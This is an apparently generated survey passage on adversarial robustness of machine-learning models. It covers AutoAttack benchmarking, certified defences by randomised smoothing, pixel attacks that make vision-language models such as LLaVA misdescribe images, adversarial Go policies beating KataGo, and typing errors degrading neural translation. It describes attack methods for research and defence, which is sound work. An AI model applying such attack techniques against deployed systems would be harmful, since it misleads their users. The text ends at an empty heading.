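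Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that works without tuning, though they accepted that no fixed test would be final. They identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice makes the attack fail. Its usual loss also has almost no gradient when a network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its predicted labels, but can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

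They solved the first problem by halving the step size whenever progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. For the second, they introduced a loss in which the scale cancels out:

−(score of the right class − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the right class scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change it. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

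AutoAttack, the resulting test, runs four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, one with the usual loss and one with the new ratio. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, using only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with budgets of about 8/255.

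| Network | Clean | PGD, usual loss | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Very large class scores | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the input can switch which units are active and make the gradient useless. The FAB attack, which needs the gradient, found no errors in this network, while random search found errors in most images. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. It was lower by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for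 eight.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks at fixed budgets. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random steps or an internal optimisation loop, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. It also accepts results from other attacks and records the lowest accuracy found.

Ranking defences at a single budget can mislead because the order can change with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that changing the budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places when they measured image changes by Euclidean length. Under the maximum norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. The researchers instead find the smallest successful change for each image and plot accuracy against the budget. Attacks stronger than AutoAttack are also possible. With 4,000 queries per image, their combinations of attacks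 did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences for Euclidean length.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench list in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.6% at 8/255. By July 2026 the best had reached 75.3%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, according to *VanillaBench* by Bunzel (2026). An attacker with full access could therefore still cause errors on about a quarter of these small images, using changes that usually leave the right answer clear to a person.

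*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet results for four adversarially trained networks, all tested with AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
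| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 images, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The attack caused errors on roughly one in five of the images that Swin-L had classified correctly.

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel compared all 186 networks on four RobustBench lists with ordinary networks. The last two columns give the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best ordinary network of any kind and then against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

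| Data and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against the best | Loss against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

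The comparison with the best ordinary network exaggerates the loss from adversarial training, because that network may be larger or have a better design. Matching networks by design is fairer, but about half of the matches are approximate. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so their 8.5-point difference is the most reliable estimate. Even so, the robust and ordinary networks often had different training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

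### Whether larger networks solve the problem

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, fitted curves to show how the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks varies with network size and the amount of training data. Its best network reached about 74% under AutoAttack. The curves levelled off near 90%, so more computing power alone would not make such networks perfectly robust. Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because some changes within the attack's size limit alter these tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits.

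*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steadier benefit from model size. The success rate of its attacks fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. But these attacks were random changes, masks over parts of the image and common corruptions, and none used the gradient. The result is therefore evidence about noise and distribution shift, and provides little information about the worst case.

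For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to defend spam classifiers so that a strong gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The classifiers were built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The computation needed grew roughly as the model size to the power of 0.55 to 0.66, so a model ten times larger needed about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much. The original training needed ten times as much, so the defence used less computation relative to training as models grew. Training against random changes to the text did not reach the target at any size, much as training on random noise had failed to protect image networks in 2014.

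Results on one text task may not carry over to images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as scaling poorly with model size. This is compatible with the text results if developers care about total training compute, which rises with model size in both accounts.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply when changes slightly exceeded the limit of 0.3 used in training. Athalye and colleagues point out that training under the maximum norm gives only limited protection under other distance measures.

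A maximum-norm budget and a Euclidean budget can each allow changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every value by up to 8/255, which gives a change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A change that long exceeds a Euclidean budget of 0.5. But the Euclidean budget allows the attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the maximum-norm budget forbids.

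Attacks within the same budget can change an input in very different ways. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks that limit the sum of all absolute changes. These attacks often concentrate the change on a few pixels. When the researchers also capped the change to each value at 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success against ordinary networks by spreading the change more widely. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks, so the outcome of a test can depend on which form of the attack it uses.

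### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns resistance to random noise into a guarantee against adversarial examples. It builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label that f gave most often.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer of g stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

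R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. With only two labels, the worst case for the defender is provably a flat boundary perpendicular to this shift. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 0.64 for a standard deviation of 0.5. Any smaller shift leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side. Because no other boundary is worse, the guarantee holds however f works.

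The guarantee covers changes far smaller than the noise. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the guaranteed radius. The gap reflects the fact that deliberately chosen changes can cause errors at smaller sizes than random ones.

The exact probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Each certificate may take many thousands of runs of the network. More noise raises R if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. A certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so certified accuracy counts only images whose stable answer is right.

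The 2019 paper certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each value by only about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. The budget of 4/255 used for Swin-L allows lengths of up to 6.1, so the certified figures and the attack results for ImageNet describe different threats. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded in May 2026 that no defence yet combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

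### Models that take images and text

Many models that answer questions about pictures use an encoder to turn the image into a list of numbers for a language model. An attacker can alter the image so that the model's text is wrong. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which pixel changes of at most 2/255 made one such model, LLaVA, describe a crane lifting concrete as a man on a lawn mower.

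Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared encoders for LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, and answers by accuracy. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The attack combined several runs of an improved PGD at 8/255.

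| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet labels only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| CLIP with robust fine-tuning (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on web images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language part | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

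Adversarial training on large numbers of images with text worked best and reduced clean performance only slightly. Even so, the best model lost more than half of its caption score and about two-fifths of its correct answers under attack. Adversarial training of a model with the ordinary encoder reduced its clean caption score to 54.8, and its score under attack was zero. The results again depended on the strength of the attack. After a single run, the FARE model had a caption score of 39.0, three times its score under the combined attack.

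An approach that takes less compute is to alter the image before the model processes it. *SmoothShift*, by Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), blurs the image slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. LLaVA's encoder divides images into patches 14 pixels wide, and an attack depends on where each pixel falls within its patch. In one example, shifting the attacked image by three pixels restored the right answer, but shifting it by 14, a full patch, did not. On questions about text in images, attacks at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 48.6% to 10.9%. SmoothShift raised accuracy on the attacked images to 42.4%, but lowered it on clean images to 45.8%.

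The attacker in this test did not know about the defence. Chen and colleagues report that SmoothShift still helps against attacks that take it into account, but earlier defences have been broken, which is a reason to wait for independent tests. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to the image also helps ordinary models, but does not protect them against attackers who know the defence fully and adapt to it.

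### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Worst-case failures also occur without small changes to ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. The programs do not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into positions where it makes serious blunders.

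The best-known strategy leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring until the adversary captures it. Every move is legal, so no perturbation budget limits the attack. Strong players would rarely reach the resulting positions. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

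KataGo became superhuman on average by playing an enormous number of games against itself, but those games did not expose this weakness. Adversarial training against the attack did not remove the weakness. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three further defences in 2024: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring strategy.

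## How typing errors broke neural translation (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018)

Image classifiers withstand random noise far better than changes chosen by an opponent, but translation systems fail even when the changes are not chosen with the model in mind. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017, presented at ICLR 2018), Belinkov and Bisk added spelling errors to the input of several leading systems, and translation quality collapsed. They call the misspelled sentences adversarial examples, but "noise" is a better description because the errors did not depend on the model.

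The paper starts from a joke that circulated online, a text with scrambled words which claims that people can read such words easily. Scrambled words do slow readers down. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, gave 30 students sentences with swapped letters in about 40% of the words. Reading speed fell from 255 words a minute to 227 when the swaps were inside words, and to 163 when they were at the beginning. The students still answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half reported not understanding a few words.

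Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version of the joke to a native speaker who did not know it, and the speaker translated it correctly. One translation system produced a fluent but unrelated sentence about Cambridge, and another copied most of the scrambled words into its English output.

### Words, subwords and characters

A neural translation system turns each unit of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and generates the translation from these vectors. If the units are whole words, the system has a fixed vocabulary and treats any word outside it, including most misspellings, as unknown.

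Subword systems avoid this by splitting rare words into pieces. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) proposed for translation. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new unit. A common word such as "wonderful" may end up as one unit, while "wodnerful" might become "wo", "dn", "er" and "ful". The vectors of these pieces need not resemble the vector of the whole word.

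Character-based systems build their vectors from letters, so they can relate "translate" to "translated" through the letter sequences the two words share. Misspellings are harder to recognise this way because a typing error destroys many of these sequences. For example, "noise" and "nosie" share no three-letter sequence and only one pair of neighbouring letters, "no".

### The BLEU score

BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches one or more human translations, called references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it in 2002. With a single reference, it works as follows:

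1. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, find the precision pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts no more often than it occurs there, so repeating "the" does not help.
2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
3. If the translation's length c is less than the reference's length r, multiply by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c).

In symbols, with BP for the brevity penalty (1 if the translation is long enough),

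BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

Researchers usually count the sequences over a whole test set and multiply the result by 100. For a simpler example with one sentence, suppose the reference is "the nurse was wonderful and very kind to me".

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse was wonderful and kind to me | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 61 |
| the nurse was wodnerful and very kind to me | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 60 |

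Leaving out "very" hardly changes the meaning, but it lowers the score almost as much as leaving a misspelled word untranslated. The untranslated word keeps 10 of the 30 sequences from matching the reference, so the score falls by 40 points although eight of the nine words are right. BLEU can fall faster than the share of correct words, so a score of 40 does not mean that 40% of a translation is correct. Papineni and colleagues report that a human translator scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two. Newer measures such as COMET score translations with a trained model.

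### Three systems and five kinds of error

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that translate into English:

- **char2char**, from *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (2016), takes in and produces single characters.
- **Nematus** works with subwords. According to *Nematus* (2017), researchers had used this toolkit to build top-performing entries in translation competitions.
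- **charCNN** builds a vector for each word by moving 1,000 filters along its letters. Each filter computes a weighted sum over six neighbouring characters at a time, and the system keeps the filter's highest value for the word.

Belinkov and Bisk used existing versions of char2char and Nematus for German and Czech. They trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks, with 235,000 French sentences, 210,000 German and 122,000 Czech. The test sentences, about 800 to 1,400 per language, also came from TED talks. Training on the same kind of text gave charCNN an advantage, so the fall in each system's score is more informative than the differences between systems.

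Four kinds of synthetic noise changed the source sentences by fixed rules.

| Noise | Rule | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last, in words of four or more letters | nosie |
| Middle scramble | Shuffle all letters except the first and last, in words of four or more letters | nisoe |
| Full scramble | Shuffle all the letters of every word | iones |
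| Keyboard typo | Replace one letter in every word with a neighbouring key | noide |

Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so they built tables of real misspellings to create natural noise. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. The tables covered 65,156 French words, 1,344 German and 6,036 Czech, with between two and three misspellings per word on average. Wherever a word in the talks had an entry, a program replaced it with one of its misspellings at random. This changed 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

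### How far the scores fell

The table gives BLEU scores for systems that had trained only on clean text.

| System | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
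| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |

One swap in each longer word lowered the German Nematus model's score by 90%, and one keyboard typo in every word lowered it by 98%. Natural errors lowered the score less, but they left more than half of the words intact, so the columns do not show which kind of error is worse. The Czech results were similar. Nematus scored highest on clean Czech text (29.65) but lowest on Czech text with swaps (2.94) or keyboard typos (1.41).

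Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether a spelling checker would help. They translated the texts with natural errors using Google Translate, then ran the originals through Google's spelling checker, always accepting the first suggestion, and translated the results.

| Language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
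| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell checker recovered about 18% of the lost score in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. A misspelled Czech word often had many possible corrections with different grammatical endings, so the first suggestion was frequently wrong. A corrector that used more of the sentence's context might have done better.

### Making letter order irrelevant

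Belinkov and Bisk first tried to remove the systems' dependence on letter order. Their meanChar system represents a word of n letters by the average of its letter vectors,

v(word) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same vector, and scrambling a word's letters cannot affect the translation. The drawback is that real words that are anagrams of each other, such as the French "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel), also share a vector, and the system can distinguish them only by the surrounding words.

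On French, meanChar scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, about 8 points below charCNN on clean text but far above it on scrambled text. On Czech it scored only 3.73, perhaps because Czech words have so many different endings. It also gave no protection against errors that change which letters a word contains. On French it scored 4.27 with keyboard typos and 12.58 with natural errors, both lower than charCNN's scores.

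### Training on misspelled text

The other remedy was to train charCNN on misspelled sentences paired with correct translations, which resembles adversarial training with noise in place of attacks. Correct translations matter because faulty sentence pairs can greatly reduce translation quality. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added German sentences to the training data whose supposed English translations were still in German. Adding an amount equal to 5% of the original data cut one system's score from 27.2 to 17.6.

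The table shows how French charCNN systems scored after different kinds of training. The average covers all six tests.

| Training noise | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 15.03 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 16.43 | 4.85 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 23.20 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 16.63 | 3.11 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 29.60 |
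| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 16.86 | 38.88 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 19.10 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 36.00 | 6.61 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 15.54 |
| Full scramble and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 18.71 | 38.22 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 35.51 |
| Full scramble, keyboard typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 31.77 | 35.25 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.70 |

Each system did well on the noise it had trained on, but this rarely carried over to other kinds. Training on fully scrambled words also protected against milder scrambling, but made keyboard typos more damaging than they were without noise training. Training on the mixture of three noises gave the best average score in all three languages, though in French it was only 0.19 points ahead of the mixture without natural errors. It also lowered scores on clean text by 3.5 to 5.6 points.

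Training on natural errors alone lowered the French score on clean text by nearly 14 points, probably because the program replaced every word that had an entry in the table, so the system never saw those words spelled correctly during training. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) also found a trade-off in its work on damaged Coptic manuscripts. Models trained with little or no noise did best on clean text but lost about 20% of their scores under the heaviest noise, while those trained with heavy noise lost about 6%.

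Belinkov and Bisk examined charCNN's filters to find out how one system could handle such different errors. A filter that gives all six positions the same weight adds up the letters it covers, regardless of their order. They therefore measured how much each filter's weights varied across positions. After training on full scrambles, the weights hardly varied, so the system had learned something close to the averaging in meanChar. The weights varied much more after training on keyboard typos or natural errors, and by an intermediate amount after training on the mixture.

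Belinkov and Bisk suggest that different filters in the mixed system specialise in different kinds of noise. The measurements are consistent with this but do not establish it, because they are averages over all 1,000 filters. A combination of even and uneven filters could have the same average as filters that are all moderately uneven.

### Whether synthetic noise prepares a system for natural errors

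None of the systems trained only on synthetic noise did well on natural errors. Their French scores ranged from 16.43 to 18.71, compared with 17.42 for the system trained without noise. Belinkov and Bisk attributed this to the nature of the errors. They examined about 40 natural errors from the German data and classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% as omissions, such as "Babysiter" for "Babysitter". Their synthetic noises rearranged or replaced letters but never added or removed any.

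Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a more favourable result with a different mixture. They left 60% of training words unchanged and applied one of four random errors to the rest, in equal shares: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one, or swapping two neighbours. They tested on TED talks with natural errors from the same sources Belinkov and Bisk used. The table gives their results for German.

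| Words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

On text with the most errors, training with synthetic noise recovered 50% of the score lost to natural errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The score on clean text changed by less than one point in each language.

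Karpukhin and colleagues also tested how much each kind of noise contributed. The scores below are for German with the most natural errors. Training on clean text gave a score of 12.49 there, and training with all four kinds of noise gave 23.34.

| Noise | Score with only this noise | Score with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
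| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Leaving out deletions removed 77% of the benefit and leaving out insertions removed 42%, while leaving out swaps made little difference. This is good evidence that Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise failed in large part because it lacked deletions and insertions. The result also fits their finding that about a third of the sampled German errors were omissions.

However, resemblance to natural errors cannot be the whole explanation. Karpukhin and colleagues found that single inserted letters made up 26.5% of the German errors in their data and single deleted letters only 16.6%, yet training on deletions helped more. They conjecture that insertions and deletions both help because shifting the remaining letters forces the filters to depend less on exact distances between letters. In Czech, 41.7% of the errors were single replaced letters, but the recovery was the smallest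 of the three languages. Random replacements may poorly imitate the ones people make, such as confusing z and s.

The two studies also differ in other ways. Belinkov and Bisk prepared one fixed noisy version of the training text and, for keyboard typos and full scrambles, applied the noise to every word. Karpukhin and colleagues kept most words clean and drew new errors each time a sentence came up. They also used a transformer, a newer type of network. Training on swaps alone raised Karpukhin and colleagues' German score by 1.55 points but slightly lowered Belinkov and Bisk's. Nobody has tested the original noises with the later training method, so it is uncertain exactly how much deletions and insertions contributed.

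### Shared error tables and unusually dense errors

The high score for training on natural errors, 36.00 in French, is weak evidence that a system trained this way could handle new misspellings. The same tables supplied the misspellings for training and testing, so the system could learn a misspelling as if it were another word. Belinkov and Bisk checked that this overlap had not reduced the share of test words that were new to the system, but this does not rule out memorising. Karpukhin and colleagues divided the natural misspellings into separate sets for training and testing. They report that training on natural errors then worked about as poorly as training without noise, perhaps because the misspellings were not varied enough.

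The test texts also contained far more errors than people usually make. Belinkov and Bisk misspelled 40% to 51% of the words. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, measured error rates in ten collections of corrected texts in four languages. The rates, which include grammatical errors, ranged from 4.7% of words in English essays by native speakers to 22.1% in Czech essays by learners. Czech web discussions had a rate of 15.6%.

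Karpukhin and colleagues' German results show that each additional 1% of misspelled words lowered the BLEU score of a system trained on clean text by about 0.6 points. At that rate, misspelling 5% of the words in a text would lower the score by about 3 points, compared with 20 or more in the headline results. Náplava and colleagues also found a roughly linear decline in several language tasks, and concluded that the number of errors mattered much more than their type.

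Náplava and colleagues also tested translation on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into a translation website. A system trained on clean text scored 43.3 on the original sentences and 50.9 on manually corrected versions. Training with synthetic errors, in proportions taken from real corrections, raised the score on the originals to 47.0, closing about half the gap, and lowered the score on the corrected versions by only 0.4. Running the original sentences through a separate grammar corrector first gave a score of only 44.1.

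Misspellings are only one way everyday writing differs from training text. On posts from the discussion site Reddit, the synthetic noise of Karpukhin and colleagues raised the score by half a point for translation from French and lowered it by the same amount for translation from English. These posts contain slang, new names and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which random changes to one letter rarely produce.

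The results for fully character-based translation also apply to few competitive systems. In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021) found that entrants in the main translation competition almost never used it. Nematus's failure was more relevant to practice because its subword method was widely used. Large language models have since become much better at handling misspellings, and *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes GPT-4's resilience as close to that of humans.

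## Whether newer language models still fail on typing errors

Large translation models no longer fail as badly on misspelled text as the systems tested in 2018 did, but small ones still do. On other tasks, typing errors still make large language models less accurate, most of all on mathematics problems. Training on one kind of error still gives limited protection against others.

### The 2018 test on newer translation systems

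Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four kinds of system. OPUS is a collection of small transformers, each trained from scratch for one language pair. NLLB is a 3.3-billion-parameter model that translates between 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model built on Llama 2 and tuned for translation between ten languages. GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model of undisclosed size.

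The systems translated a standard set of sentences between English and German, French, Korean or Portuguese, in both directions. Each test added one kind of error to 10% to 100% of the source words, by swapping two adjacent characters, deleting one, doubling one, or replacing one with the character on a neighbouring key.

Peters and Martins scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to rate a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and a human translation. COMET always received the clean source sentence, so the misspellings could affect the score only through the translation. For each system and kind of error, they then fitted a straight line,

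change in COMET score ≈ b × p,

where p is the share of words with an error. The slope b is the number of points a system would gain or lose if every word contained an error, so a slope near zero means that errors do little harm. The table gives the results for English to German.

| System | Clean score | Slope, swaps | Slope, deletions | Slope, doubled letters | Slope, wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
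| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

If 10% of the words in a text contain swaps, the expected loss (the slope times 0.1) is 7.4 points for OPUS, 2.2 for NLLB, 1.9 for Tower and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 grows from 3.9 points on clean text to about 10.9.

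These are rough estimates, because the slope mainly reflects heavily damaged text. The least-squares slope of a line through zero is b = Σpᵢdᵢ / Σpᵢ², where dᵢ is the change in score at noise level pᵢ. The loss per misspelled word therefore counts 100 times as much at p = 1 as at p = 0.1. If the true curve bends, the loss at p = 0.1 could be larger or smaller than the line predicts.

OPUS had the steepest slope in all eight directions and for all four kinds of error. GPT-3.5 did worst on Korean source text, where its slope for swaps was −20.89, compared with −3.76 to −6.78 in the other seven directions.

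### Posts from social media

Peters and Martins also used a collection of Reddit posts in which only about 2.2% of the English words are misspelled. GPT-3.5 still scored highest (81.33 from English to French) and OPUS lowest (77.51), but the posts have no corrected versions, so it is hard to separate the effect of spelling from the effects of slang and subject matter.

A second collection, mostly from Twitter, pairs each post with a manually cleaned version. In the English posts, 6.9% of the words needed changing. The collection has no human translations, so Peters and Martins used a model that estimates translation quality without them. Translating the original post instead of the cleaned one lowered estimated quality by 2.8 to 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.2 to 2.7 for NLLB, 1.5 to 2.2 for Tower and 0.7 to 1.3 for GPT-3.5, depending on the languages.

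The ranking matches the one from synthetic errors, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. But GPT-3.5 lost 1.15 points from English to German, while its slope for swaps would predict a loss of only about 0.3. Although the two scores are not strictly comparable, GPT-3.5 may handle single swapped letters better than the way people write online.

### Size and training data

OPUS is the smallest of the four systems and the only one limited to a single language pair, so either difference might explain its fragility. Peters and Martins added two multilingual models of similar size, NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B, and tested them on English-to-French translation with swap errors in the input. NLLB-1.3B declined about as slowly as the larger NLLB, while M2M-1.2B did nearly as badly as OPUS, so neither size nor the number of languages fully explains the difference.

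In studies of language models on other tasks, size also had a limited effect on robustness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages. With errors in 10% of words, the smallest tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. In the Qwen family, however, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between size and robustness. On one reasoning benchmark, Phi-4 lost the most, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly.

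*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) gives another example of typing errors affecting two models of equal size very differently. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate of 41 models at identifying what a user wanted from a clean request, but with typing errors it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 1.3 points. The test used 500 requests and one random set of errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

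Training data could explain such differences, since text from the web contains many misspellings. Zhao and colleagues suggest this because models did better with their simulated errors, which followed keyboard layouts and typing habits, than with random ones. With 70% of words misspelled, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters solved 38.8% of mathematics problems with the realistic errors and 12.0% with the random ones. However, it solved only 16.4% with human errors from Wikipedia's edit history. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so they are a poor test of the idea. No study here varied the number of misspellings in the training data while keeping everything else the same.

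### Questions and mathematics problems

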